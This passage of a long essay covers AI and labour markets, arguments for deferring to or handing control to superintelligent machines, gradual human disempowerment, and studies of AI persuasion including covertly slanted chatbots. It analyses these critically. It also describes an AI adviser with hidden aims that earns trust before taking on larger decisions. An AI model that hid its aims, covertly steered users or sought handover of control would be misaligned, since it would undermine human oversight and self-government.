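Legal responsibility is the premium most closely connected with thinking. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) disputes Restrepo's conclusion that people would not be missed. It argues that the main limit on growth is the cost of human verification, and that people will move into setting machines' goals, checking the results and taking on liability. The point about checking already looks doubtful in mathematics, where Lean verifies proofs that no person has read.

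Liability should last longer, because a court can fine or imprison a person who signs off a dangerous bridge. But it may not provide many jobs. If an engineer used to spend 40 hours designing a bridge and now spends one hour reviewing a machine's design, the same number of bridges needs a fortieth of the engineers. The signature is also partly a form of insurance, which a company with enough money could provide without any engineer. Legislators could also remove the signature requirement if human review turned out to add delays and errors.

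Even where buyers prefer a person, pay depends on how many people offer the work. If millions of former office workers became carers and musicians, they would compete with one another and push wages down. Restrepo argues that some supplementary jobs might not be automated, partly because so many people are already available to do them that automation isn't worth the computing power. A premium for human work could therefore keep many people employed without paying them well.

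### Young workers in 2026

The best evidence so far of AI's effect on jobs concerns people at the start of their careers. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found no sign of widespread job losses across the economy in US payroll records up to June 2026. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by about 11% since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, while employment of the same age group in less exposed occupations had grown by about 10%. Employment in the exposed group was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81), compared with 15% lower a year earlier. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

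Employers seem to have hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more, and base pay has hardly changed. The declines are concentrated in jobs where people use AI to automate tasks and in jobs that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures. Employment of experienced workers has grown in jobs that depend on knowledge gained through practice, but it is unclear where the next generation will gain that knowledge.

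Iscenko and Millet (2026) argue that AI can't have started the decline, because job vacancies in the most exposed fifth of occupations peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT. They attribute the later fall in employment to companies not replacing people who left. The timing is a strong objection to blaming AI for the first part of the decline, but it is weaker at explaining why the gap was still widening in 2026. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that the gap remains when they leave out technology firms or allow for rising interest rates. They also list reasons to doubt that AI caused the gap, including that it shrinks when they account for education and is larger in their data than in national surveys.

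The French results look similar. *Generative AI*, a study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues published by the Banque de France in October 2026, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations. According to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026), permanent hires of 21- to 29-year-olds fell by 28.3% in the most exposed occupations and 7.5% in the least exposed, and the difference was much smaller for older workers. Fewer contracts also ended, and total employment did not differ significantly between firms that used AI intensively and other firms.

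In Canada, by contrast, employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025 whether or not a job was exposed to AI, according to a Statistics Canada study, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026). MoneySense's *Little evidence AI to blame for decline in youth hiring* reports that a newer Statistics Canada study found little evidence that AI caused the fall in youth hiring. Canadian businesses have hired less overall since AI chatbots became widely available, whether or not the jobs are exposed to AI, according to Signal49's *AI on the Horizon*.

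But the country's central bank found something closer to the American pattern. The Logic reports that the gap in job-finding rates between workers with the lowest and highest exposure grew from 2.2 percentage points in the period from 2015 to 2019 to 13.9 in 2025, with almost no difference in how often people lost or left their jobs. The bank's researchers warned that this doesn't establish AI as the only cause. A study of total employment can miss such a change, because most people employed at any given time were hired earlier.

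Even if AI caused the whole gap, we could not tell from the results which wage model is right. All the models allow for a period when machines do some tasks and people do the rest, and they differ mainly on what happens when few tasks are left for people. Strong demand for experienced workers could mean that harder tasks will never run out, or that pay is about to drop, because wages rise as the remaining tasks become scarce and fall once machines can do the last one.

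Larger effects have also had little time to appear. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) says that studies can't yet determine AI's total effect on employment, partly because firms' use of it is still modest. In a Banque de France survey of about 7,000 firms in early 2026, Genre and Parpais found that two-thirds of those with at least 20 employees used generative AI, mainly in support functions. The firms expected a moderately negative effect on jobs over the next three years.

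Better evidence would come from occupations in which machines can do every task. If pay there fell towards the cost of running the machines, that cost would be capping wages. If workers kept moving into new tasks at equal or better pay, Korinek and Suh's more hopeful scenario would look more likely.

### Who owns the machines

If wages fall, people's living standards will depend on what else they receive. Suppose an economy's annual income is 100 units, of which workers earn 60. AI raises that income to 1,000, but total wages fall to 50. Labour's share drops from 60% to 5%, and someone who lives on wages alone is worse off even though the economy is ten times as rich. The owners of the machines now receive 950. A 10% tax on that would raise 95, and if the government gave the money to workers, their total income would be 145, more than twice the original 60.

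Restrepo mentions two ways to share the gains. Governments could tax them to fund a universal income, or treat computing as a public resource, like land, and distribute what it earns. Broad private ownership, for example through pension funds, would also help, but people with few savings would get little from it. Countries that own few data centres would find it harder to share the gains, because most of the income they needed to tax would be earned abroad.

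If output does grow that much, the workers' share would be easy to fund, but getting the owners to agree to it may be harder. Restrepo points out that the economy would collapse if half of all workers stopped today, but in the economy he describes, nobody would miss them. A threat to strike would then carry little weight, so workers might have to secure their share while their labour was still needed.

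## Who should decide if machines also judge better?

Legislators will have to decide how to share the income that machines produce, and a superintelligence might make that decision better too. In his 2003 paper, Bostrom wrote that "to the extent that ethics is a cognitive pursuit", a superintelligence could easily surpass people in the quality of its moral thinking. If so, people might have reason to give up making the important decisions as well as producing most new knowledge.

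### Facts, means and ends

People could hand over three jobs to machines: finding facts, choosing means and setting ends. Suppose a city is considering a lower speed limit. Someone has to estimate the facts, such as that the change would prevent four deaths a year and add two minutes to the average trip. Someone has to choose a means of enforcing it, such as cameras or speed bumps. And someone has to set the end by deciding how much extra travel time is acceptable to save a life.

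A superintelligence would by definition be better than people at finding facts and working out how to reach a goal. Whether it could also be better at choosing goals depends on Bostrom's condition that moral questions have correct answers that careful thinking can discover. If they do, a better thinker should get more of them right. If the right trade-off depends only on what the residents care about, a machine could predict their preferences, but there would be no further moral truth to discover.

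Even then, a machine could improve people's moral reasoning by finding inconsistencies in it. Suppose a government spends $10 million for each life it saves on the railways and $1 million for each one on the roads. Moving $10 million from railways to roads would save ten lives and lose one. Officials would probably want to know about the difference, even if they have a reason for it.

In practice the three jobs overlap, because choosing the means also settles some of the ends. Speed cameras record where people drive, so a city that chooses them over speed bumps also accepts some loss of privacy. If a machine makes that choice for the city, it also decides whether the loss is acceptable.

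A machine could also understand ethics better than any philosopher and still pursue some other goal, just as a fraudster can know that fraud is wrong. Bostrom pointed out that the designers would specify a superintelligence's original motivations.

### The case for deference

If a machine reliably judges better than the person it advises, overruling it makes outcomes worse on average. As with doctors and diagnostic AI, a correction helps only if the person is right more often than the machine when they disagree. Someone who can't tell when the machine is wrong will do best by never overruling it.

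*Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) attributes a strong version of this argument to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and others. They argue that people would be unreasonable, and perhaps morally wrong, to keep control once AI had proved better than anyone at curing diseases or averting disasters. Supporters compare this with self-driving cars. If human drivers killed 1,000 people a year in some country and machines would kill only 200, every year of delay would mean 800 more deaths. Many of the dead would be passengers and pedestrians who had no say in who was driving.

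But driving is an unusually easy case. Nearly everyone agrees that a car should reach its destination without hurting anybody, and the passenger still chooses the destination. Crash statistics soon show whether the machines are safer, and a government can take them off the road if they are not. A pension reform is harder to judge because its results may take decades to appear and people disagree about what would count as success.

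Amodei does not seem to want people to defer to machines on everything. According to Mills, he also expects people to keep many decisions for themselves, even some that a machine would make better.

### Does knowing better give anyone the right to rule?

The philosopher David Estlund argues that expertise does not by itself give someone authority over others. He calls the opposite assumption the expert/boss fallacy. A doctor may know much better than her patient that he should stop drinking, but this gives her no right to lock his drinks cabinet.

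Estlund thinks political power needs a justification that every reasonable person could accept. People may agree that some citizens are wiser than others, but they can reasonably disagree about which ones. A ruler who took power by claiming to be wiser would therefore govern many people who had good reason to reject that claim.

A machine with an extraordinary record might overcome part of this objection. A devout Catholic and a secular utilitarian could both come to trust its forecasts of unemployment. They would be much less likely to accept it as an authority on euthanasia, because they disagree about what would make an answer correct.

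Estlund's argument also allows people to delegate. Many legislatures let an independent central bank set interest rates, but they define its task and can change the law if they dislike the results. Voters could give a machine similar powers over a limited range of decisions.

Amodei made a related argument when he denied wanting people to surrender their free will to AI. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that he wrote that society should not give up "legitimacy or self-determination" for efficiency or security. He compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, where faster decisions would not justify losing self-government. He also distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it complete a task from beginning to end, such as designing a cancer drug.

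This protects people's right to decide but leaves open how they should use it. Legislators with full legal authority might still have good reasons to follow a machine's advice every time. They would then never use their veto, and after twenty years they might no longer know enough to use it well.

### Trusting an adviser nobody can check

Another philosopher, John Danaher, uses the word "algocracy" for a system in which algorithms make or strongly shape public decisions. He worries that such a system could produce good results and still lack legitimacy, because citizens who could not follow its reasons could not properly take part in decisions or challenge them. For example, a disabled man might lose his benefits because a model has judged him fit for work. If an official had made the decision, the man could ask for the reasons and show that one was false. If no one can understand the model's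 reasons, he can complain about the result but has nothing specific to dispute.

One reply is that citizens already live under decisions they can't follow. Few voters could explain how a central bank forecasts inflation. Philosophers call this epistemic dependence, which means believing something on another's word because you can't check the reasons yourself. Nobody can avoid it. A patient depends on a doctor, the doctor depends on researchers who ran drug trials, and the researchers depend on statisticians and chemists.

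Patients can check a doctor indirectly. They can ask for a second opinion, and other doctors decide who gets a licence. If something goes badly wrong, a court can call an expert witness. These safeguards work because other people can follow the doctor's reasoning, so they stop working if no human expert can follow a machine's reasoning. Mathematicians can use a proof checker to confirm a theorem they don't yet understand, but no similar program can confirm that a tax reform is wise.

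People could instead rely on the machine's record, but only a long record would justify much trust. Suppose a machine has made 300 comparable decisions without a serious mistake. If it actually made serious mistakes 1% of the time, it would still have about a 5% chance of such a clean record (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so 300 successes can't comfortably rule out that error rate. No country will ever have 300 comparable decisions about war or its constitution.

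A good record on small decisions is also weaker evidence about large ones, because an adviser with hidden aims would have good reason to give excellent advice until people trusted it with something important.

A second machine could provide a useful second opinion, but only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If two advisers are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong only 1% of the time. If they are copies of the same model, they may both be wrong 10% of the time, and their agreement is almost no evidence that they are right. Models from different companies probably fall in between, since developers train them on much of the same text.

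Motives matter too. Passengers can't check a pilot's decisions, but they know the pilot wants to land safely, because the pilot is on the same plane. They have no such assurance about a machine's motives.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within five to twenty years "all humans will just have no idea what is happening anymore", including in finance, politics and science. People might then keep all their formal powers but be unable to tell whether they were using them well. The case for deferring to machines is therefore strongest where people agree on the goals, results appear quickly, and someone can reverse a mistake, but weakest for decisions that would make the deference permanent.

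### How people could lose influence without a takeover

People might end up with little influence even if they never make such a permanent decision. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how many small handovers to AI could lead to this without any machine seizing power.

Kulveit and colleagues start by observing that economies, states and cultures broadly serve people, though very imperfectly. This is partly because people steer these systems deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy. The systems also serve people because they depend on human workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. The researchers think this dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

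The economy is the clearest example of this link. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and pay for labour has stayed near 60% of it for over a century. Companies grow and ship coffee because people will pay for it, and most people can pay because someone needs their work. If machines do the work, people no longer earn that money. Companies would then have less reason to make what ordinary people want, and more reason to supply the machines' owners or the machines themselves.

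Competition would push companies in this direction even if nobody intended it. A company that insisted on human approval for every decision would lose business to faster rivals. Workers and employers would also stop investing in skills they expected machines to take over, which would leave fewer people with those skills and make the machines more necessary.

Governments also need people to pay taxes, run offices and fight wars. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need gave governments reasons to fund schools and extend political rights. They compare an AI-powered government to a "rentier state", which lives on income such as oil revenue. Such a state needs less from its citizens, and its rulers can use the money to keep the army and the wealthy loyal. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies might become similarly unresponsive to its citizens.

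Even a dictator needs soldiers and police officers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd, but automated forces might not refuse. Better surveillance could also let a government stop a protest before it began, and people would lose the threat of revolt as a last resort.

The least familiar part of Kulveit and colleagues' argument is about culture. They treat ideas and customs a little like living things that need human hosts to spread. Ideas that destroyed their followers tended to disappear with them, though harmful ideas have often flourished. If machines can create and spread ideas among themselves, an idea could survive however much it harmed people.

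Kulveit and colleagues doubt that one of these systems would correct the others. Governments could tax the machines and pay everyone an income, for example, but this would make people depend on the state just as the state stopped depending on them. Companies could also spend their growing wealth on lobbying and advertising, and so weaken the laws and attitudes that might have restrained them.

In the milder outcome, people would be rich but have little say over the future. In the worse one, machines would outbid people for land and energy, and people would struggle to afford necessities in a booming economy. In both outcomes, people as a whole could lose influence even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

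### Would people let it happen?

One objection is that people would notice their loss of influence and stop it. They have begun to notice. Castro cites a 2026 Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 57% of Americans opposed building a data centre in their community. Kulveit and colleagues answer that economic growth could hide the loss, and that any company or country that held back alone would lose out to its competitors. The reply is reasonable, but it doesn't show that resistance would fail, because voters still have most of their power and could use it before they lose it.

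Another objection is that people can keep political power without being economically useful. Retired people do little paid work, yet governments take great care not to offend them because they vote. But the officials, judges and soldiers in their societies are all human, and most of them expect to retire one day.

The comparison with oil states is also inconclusive. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found a large oil field in 1969, and it remains one. Strong institutions can evidently survive a government's access to easy money. But Norway still needed its citizens to staff those institutions, so its example tests only part of the argument.

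Good machine advisers might also help. If everyone had access to one that understood politics better than any minister, people could ask it which policies would take away their influence. If they could trust the answers, they would notice the threat, but competition could still keep them from avoiding it. A manager who knows that universal automation will leave everyone worse off may still automate, because holding back alone would ruin the company.

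*Gradual Disempowerment* also assumes that AI keeps improving while people's position gets worse. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that several such accounts assume uninterrupted technological progress. But mass unemployment or political unrest could interrupt that progress, by reducing investment or leading a government to close data centres, long before people had lost all influence.

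The argument gives good reasons to expect one source of human influence to weaken if machines replace most labour. It doesn't show that the other sources would fail too, and nobody can reliably estimate how likely that is. The economic part is the most convincing, since the loss of wages follows from models economists already use. The claim about culture depends on an analogy with evolution and has much less evidence.

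### Developers who favour a handover

In *Handing over humanity*, the writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) describes meeting people who build AI and expect humanity to hand over control deliberately. One developer at a large AI company told her that he didn't prefer permanent rule by a machine, hopefully a benevolent one, but saw no alternative once superintelligence arrived. He considered such rule "much better than what I actually fear most", which was that everyone might die.

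Teslo found that many people there saw such a handover as one of the better outcomes. She discusses an essay in which the blogger Scott Alexander imagines that people have built a godlike AI and are satisfied that it fully shares their values. In that case, he writes, "I'd rather let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity".

Teslo replies that it is unclear how anyone could establish that the machine was benevolent. She also can't see what democracy would mean under such a ruler, or when most of humanity would have agreed to it. She objects that even these hopeful plans include little about how people would remain useful to one another. She does not claim that a handover will happen, and notes that working on a technology doesn't make someone good at predicting its effects on society.

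Alexander's condition assumes benevolence, so it does not answer her doubt about it. Her point about consent is harder to answer, because it would apply even to a machine that was certainly benevolent. A defender could reply that such a machine would hand most decisions back because people want to govern themselves. But they would then govern themselves only as long as the machine allowed it. Philosophers in the republican tradition similarly argue that a slave with a kind master is not free, even if the master never gives a harsh order.

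The popularity of this view is uncertain. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, reports Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports a handover, with more support inside the AI companies. Teslo had lived in San Francisco for only three weeks when she first published her essay, so the figure is best treated as rough. Mills's sources say some Anthropic employees agree that people will one day safely cede authority to superintelligent machines, and that doing so will often be right. A company spokesperson replied that Anthropic trains its models not to undermine human oversight.

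Leaders of rival companies have publicly rejected the idea. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that offering to cure cancer in exchange for all human control over the future would be "a terrible sales pitch", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). Both companies compete with Anthropic for customers and public approval. Amodei complained that some chief executives repeat such slogans without changing their products.

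Many who expect a handover may think they have no choice. In a Harvard lecture later published as *The Silent Consensus* (2026), Dean Ball of OpenAI discussed what he calls the industry's "silent consensus" that machines will replace people as the main force in society. He said it was a consensus "because people share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they agree it is good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026).

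In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that a handover is a bad solution but argues that the companies have nothing better. Every alternative he knows of is at least as bad, except not building superintelligence. If he is right, anyone who thinks people can stop or limit development, as Altman and Greg Brockman proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, has much less reason to accept rule by a machine as the lesser evil.

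### Would human judgement stay independent?

Voters and legislators can act as a check on machines only if the machines don't determine what they think. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested how easily AI can change people's minds. Participants rated a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again.

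The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics, and the researchers paid them to prepare. They shifted opinions 8.3 points more than a conversation on an unrelated topic did, and AI shifted them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments matched the AI's average.

Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, debaters who had practised against it did as well as it did. Across the study's 13 groups, persuaders who made more checkable claims changed more minds, but a correlation among so few groups doesn't prove that the claims were the cause.

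The participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. How strongly they felt that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate. Being convinced by such a system is therefore weak evidence that it is right. This also complicates consent, because if a public voted for a handover after months of discussion with AI, the vote might mainly reflect how persuasive the AI was.

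Five to ten months later, however, the AI's influence had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people the researchers surveyed again. The human persuaders' influence had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero.

People outside an experiment also rarely debate a policy with a chatbot. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a more realistic danger, that a company might quietly slant its chatbot. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters to use it for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's version argued against each user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Another group used an ordinary version and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

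The open conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, roughly ten times as much as the covert arguments, which moved it by 0.034. If the policy had been on a ballot, the open conversation would have produced a shift of about 21 percentage points and the covert arguments a shift of about 1 point. The 1-point shift could easily have been due to chance.

The chatbot had few chances to bring up basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the users in the covert group had seen any mention of it, so the researchers added an economics story and suggested topics to the platform, but 40% still never encountered the subject. This low exposure explains only part of why the covert arguments had less effect than the open conversation. If they had no effect on people who never saw them, their average effect on the rest was about 0.057 standard deviations (0.034 ÷ 0.6), less than a sixth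 of the effect of the open conversation. The covert arguments were probably weak mainly because they were passing remarks, which appeared in only two or three conversations per user on average.

These results are reassuring about chatbots that people use to plan a holiday or fix a spreadsheet, but less so about advisers. A legislator who asks a machine how to vote has already raised the subject and wants a full answer, so the machine does not need an opportunity to bring it up.

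A smaller test by Velez and colleagues comes closer to that situation. They paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had instructions either to present social media favourably or to give a balanced view. The favourable version moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the effect of the covert arguments over eight weeks, and an effect of 0.101 remained three weeks later. Someone who consulted a slanted adviser every day would hear its arguments again long before the effect wore off.

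## Could human life keep its purpose?

Even if people keep control of their machines, share the wealth fairly and stay free, they might find that nobody needs anything from them. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) asks what would give life meaning in a "solved world", where human effort serves no practical purpose and people can reshape their own bodies and minds. He explained in a 2025 interview, Young and Profiting's *Nick Bostrom*, that he takes no position in the book on how likely such a future is.

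Good futures are hard to describe. In another interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *The Path to Utopia, with Nick Bostrom*, Bostrom says that a world without childhood leukaemia would plainly be better than this one, but that anyone who keeps adding improvements eventually arrives at a world that no longer seems attractive. He suspects this is because people's goals are tied to their present circumstances, so a very different life looks like somebody else's. Cave (2026) argues in *Principles for a New Utopianism* that people should still try to describe a good future because they have to decide which changes they want from AI, but that they should do so with humility after the turmoil of the twentieth century.

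### Losing a job and losing the point

Bostrom calls the loss of paid work "shallow redundancy". He thinks people could cope with it if schools stopped training children for jobs and taught them to enjoy conversation, music and nature. In 2025 he said that "the goal is full unemployment", according to Futurism's *Philosopher's Groan*, though he added that people would need new grounds for self-worth and dignity.

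"Deep redundancy" means that almost nothing, paid or unpaid, requires human effort any longer. Rich people who don't need to work still train at the gym, run charities and decorate their houses. In a solved world, a pill could do for the body what hours on a treadmill do now, and a machine with accurate information about its owner's taste could choose better curtains than the owner would.

A woman might spend her evenings learning higher mathematics for several reasons. If she hopes to earn a living from it, machines do the work more cheaply. If she wants to prove something new, they will probably prove it first. If she wants to know the subject, technicians could write the knowledge directly into her brain. If she enjoys the feeling of working things out, a drug or an implant could supply it. Her studies keep their point only if she wants to have worked the mathematics out herself, because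 no shortcut can give her that.

Studying could keep its practical purpose long after most jobs had gone, because writing knowledge directly into a brain would be extremely hard. In *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (Bi, 2025), Bostrom explains that a machine would have to read perhaps trillions of connections between neurons, work out what they encode, and change them without damaging old memories or altering the person's character. He considers this a task for a mature superintelligence.

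Raising children could become redundant in the same sense. The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work, what’s left* places this in the more radical of two scenarios in the book. A machine might be better than a parent at changing nappies, teaching and comforting a frightened child. Bostrom still thinks something would be lost if it replaced the parent, even if it looked identical and the child never noticed, because the relationship between those two people would have ended. A parent's effort is part of what makes the relationship valuable, whereas sweating on a treadmill is only a means to being fit.

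### Are the remaining values make-believe?

The Independent reports that Bostrom describes "five rings of defence" against futility: pleasure, rich experience, activity done for its own sake, purposes that people adopt, and ties to other people and traditions. One could object that these are only ways of keeping busy, like a toy steering wheel that lets a toddler think she is driving.

The objection doesn't apply to pleasure, because a pleasant feeling is real whatever causes it, just as a headache is. Bostrom thinks pleasure might matter more than anything else on the list, and that people who look down on it might change their minds if they could try what future technology would offer. Such a change of mind would be weak evidence of pleasure's value, since people who try heroin may also change their minds about heroin.

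Technology could also produce the feeling of meaning. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* points out that people often call a drug trip or a mystical vision the most meaningful experience of their lives, and that engineers in a solved world could easily supply such experiences. Boredom and emptiness would then be curable, but someone can feel that life is meaningful and be mistaken. Bostrom discusses a man who spends his life counting the blades of grass on a college lawn and loves every minute of it. Many people would still say that his life lacks something.

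Rich experience means taking pleasure in something, such as a beautiful landscape or a deep proof. This isn't make-believe either, because a proof is just as true when a machine found it. A bigder difficulty is that novelty may run out. Bostrom thinks there may be only a limited number of discoveries as important as evolution or relativity, after which scientists would be left with details such as the gut microbes of one species of beetle. Falling in love for the 501st time also couldn't be as special as the first. He suggests that very long-lived people might save some mysteries for later. They would be choosing not to look up the answers, but they could still feel real suspense, as readers do when they avoid the last page of a detective novel.

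People also sing in the shower and walk in the hills without wanting any result. The objection doesn't apply to these activities, because nobody pretends they are useful. But few people could fill a life with them, since most absorbing activities involve trying to achieve something.

People can give themselves a purpose by adopting a goal. Bostrom's example is golf. No one needs a ball to be in a hole, and a golfer could carry it there by hand. Golfers make using only a club part of the goal, which makes it difficult to reach. People in a solved world could similarly decide to reach a goal using only their own abilities.

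The objection has some force here, and Bostrom says that some people would call these purposes fake. They require real skill and effort, and people can fail at them, but nothing bad happens if the golfer goes home after nine holes. The same goes for climbing Mount Everest, another adopted purpose. Today a climber can't avoid risking her life. In a solved world, a machine could presumably rescue her at any moment, so she would be in danger only while she refused its help.

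Ties to other people are a better answer to the objection. If a friend asks you to speak at his wedding, he probably wants to hear what you think of him, so a better speech by a machine would not satisfy him. Traditions can work the same way. A religious community that built robots to perform its rituals would hardly have kept them alive. Bostrom admits that the simplest version of this idea, in which two friends adopt wishes to give each other something to do, sounds artificial. But in ordinary life people already have such wishes without inventing them.

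These ties are the source of purpose that best survives the objection, but they will give people a purpose only as long as people want one another, and that could change. Spencer Greenberg, who interviewed Bostrom for the podcast, said a friend would still rather talk about her problems with him than with an AI, but that she no longer felt this way about all her friends. Bostrom wonders whether a generation that grows up with AI companions will regard the preference for human ones as a hang-up.

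Bostrom also expects people to notice reasons for acting that they now overlook. He compares these "quiet values" to stars, which are there all day but become visible only after sunset. People might care more about honouring their ancestors, or about giving their lives a beautiful shape, once they no longer had diseases and injustice to fight. That seems plausible for people who already feel such reasons faintly, but it is hard to tell whether these reasons could fill a whole life.

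### A life of games

The philosopher Bernard Suits had already described a utopia with nothing left to do in *The Grasshopper* (1978), a dialogue named after the insect in Aesop's fable that sings all summer while the ants work. He defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A runner in a 400-metre race wants to reach the finishing line but stays on the track, because there would be no race without the rule against cutting across the grass.

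In Suits's utopia, machines satisfy every material need, nobody has psychological troubles, and scientists have discovered everything. A character named John Striver wants to build a house, although he could have one just by asking. Another, William Seeker, wants to solve a scientific problem without looking up the answer. Both choose an obstacle they could easily avoid, so by Suits's definition carpentry and science have become games. He argued that everything people did there would be a game. He did not consider this a loss, because people would choose to play games once they no longer had to do anything.

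Suits evidently saw that a life of games might satisfy people only if they forgot they were playing. He ended with his grasshopper imagining that people like Striver and Seeker can't bear to feel useless, so they persuade themselves that houses built by hand are better and that someone needs to solve the old problems again. Others come to agree, and the utopia ends when everyone believes they are doing essential work.

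John Danaher defends a life devoted to games in *Automation and Utopia* (2019). He accepts that machines will weaken the connection between what people do and the good things that happen in the world. But he argues that players can still master a skill for its own sake, as a craftsman does, and that part of the value of an achievement lies in its difficulty. A marathon is worth finishing even though a car could cover the distance in under an hour. The other players are real people, so generosity or courage towards them is real too. Danaher adds that much of ordinary life already resembles a game, with ranks and rules that people invented.

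Chess players keep competing even though a machine would beat them all, which shows that a game can be worth playing when nothing depends on it. It is much harder to believe that a whole life could be worth living if nothing depended on what we did. Chess players' experience doesn't show this, because they also have children to bring up and bills to pay.

### Does something real have to depend on it?

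A firefighter carries a child out of a burning house, and an actor performs the same rescue on a film set. They could be equally skilled and exhausted, but most people would say the firefighter did something more meaningful, because the child would have died without her.

The philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory of meaning fits this judgement. In his review of *Deep Utopia*, Hammerton (2024) explains that Metz thinks a meaningful life has to produce value in the world. People whose efforts were entirely redundant could not do that. Agatonović (2025) raises the related worry that autonomous machines would threaten work's traditional role as a means of self-realisation.

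Bostrom replies that people could still orient themselves towards the good by loving and appreciating it, which would be easier in a solved world because there would be more good to appreciate. He asks why that should not be enough for a meaningful life. Hammerton finds the discussion effective but points out that Bostrom doesn't systematically defend his own theory of meaning against its rivals. Bostrom also suggests that great pleasure and beauty might make up for a lack of meaning, but he doesn't explain how to weigh them against meaning.

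People who want something real to depend on their efforts need there to be problems for them to solve. A firefighter is needed only if there are fires. In 1980 the World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated, which ended the work of the people who had been vaccinating against it. It would have been monstrous to keep the disease in circulation so that they could go on saving lives. If that is right, nobody should preserve suffering to give people a purpose. A world without such problems could then be better overall, even if people in it achieved less than a firefighter does.

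Perhaps people could learn to want purpose less. In the review *deep utopia* (2024), Bayesian Investor notes that Bostrom only briefly mentions Eastern traditions that discourage attachment to purpose, and considers their approach a stronger answer than his main ones. The reviewer also expects that anyone who lived for millions of years would feel very differently about needing a purpose. Many monks and nuns find such detachment rewarding, but they usually reach it through years of practice, which many of them regard as the purpose of their lives.

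### Is thinking worth only what it produces?

Deep redundancy seems so threatening partly because the idea relies on judging an activity by its results and asking whether a machine could get them more easily. Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, objects to a similar way of thinking in how people talk about AI. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (2024), she argues that the word "superhuman" devalues human agency and blurs the difference between a conscious mind and a tool. At a conference in 2023, she asked the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio how a system without self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence could become superhuman merely by solving problems faster.

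Vallor is right that thinking is more than a way of producing answers. When the woman in the earlier example finally understands a theorem, that is an event in her life, and a machine that proved the theorem years ago has not understood it for her. The same is true of grieving for a friend or making up one's mind about God. Someone who values thinking for this reason has much less to fear from deep redundancy.

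The word "superhuman" need not imply anything about worth. Bostrom defines superintelligence only by intellectual performance, so a machine could meet his definition without being "more than human". Using a different word would not make people's help needed again, either.

Vallor also wrote that the most ordinary human does vastly more than the most powerful AI system. That may still be true of a human life as a whole, but it is much harder to defend for intellectual work now that machines have solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Her claim that AI tools are "dark inside" is uncertain too, and Bostrom thinks some artificial companions may be conscious or become so. The worth of human thinking should not depend on whether machines are conscious, since the woman's understanding of her theorem would still be her own even if a machine had experiences.

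### Living among superior minds

In the 2010 paper that set out his three steps to superintelligence, David Chalmers listed four possible outcomes for people in a world with far superior minds: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration.

Isolation means living apart from the machines, perhaps in a virtual world. Effort would matter again there, because farmers would have to grow food and doctors would have to find cures. But patients would sometimes die of diseases that the machines outside could treat. Parents who knew this would have to refuse help for a sick child to protect everyone's sense of purpose. Few would refuse it, and keeping parents unaware of the treatments would mean deceiving them.

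Chalmers worried that inferiority, which means living alongside the machines as lesser minds, would make human lives less significant. Chapman (2026), in *Meaning after an AI eucatastrophe*, expects that if people survive and remain human, they "won't be all that different" from people today. If he is right, conditions people already know should offer some guide to life as lesser minds.

Retirement is the most familiar comparison. Many retired people are happy, which shows that adults can live well without a job. But they have usually done decades of work that others needed, and can look back on it with pride. They also still do useful unpaid work, such as cooking, looking after grandchildren and sitting with sick friends. A child born into a solved world would have no career to look back on, and machines could do the cooking and much of the caring as well.

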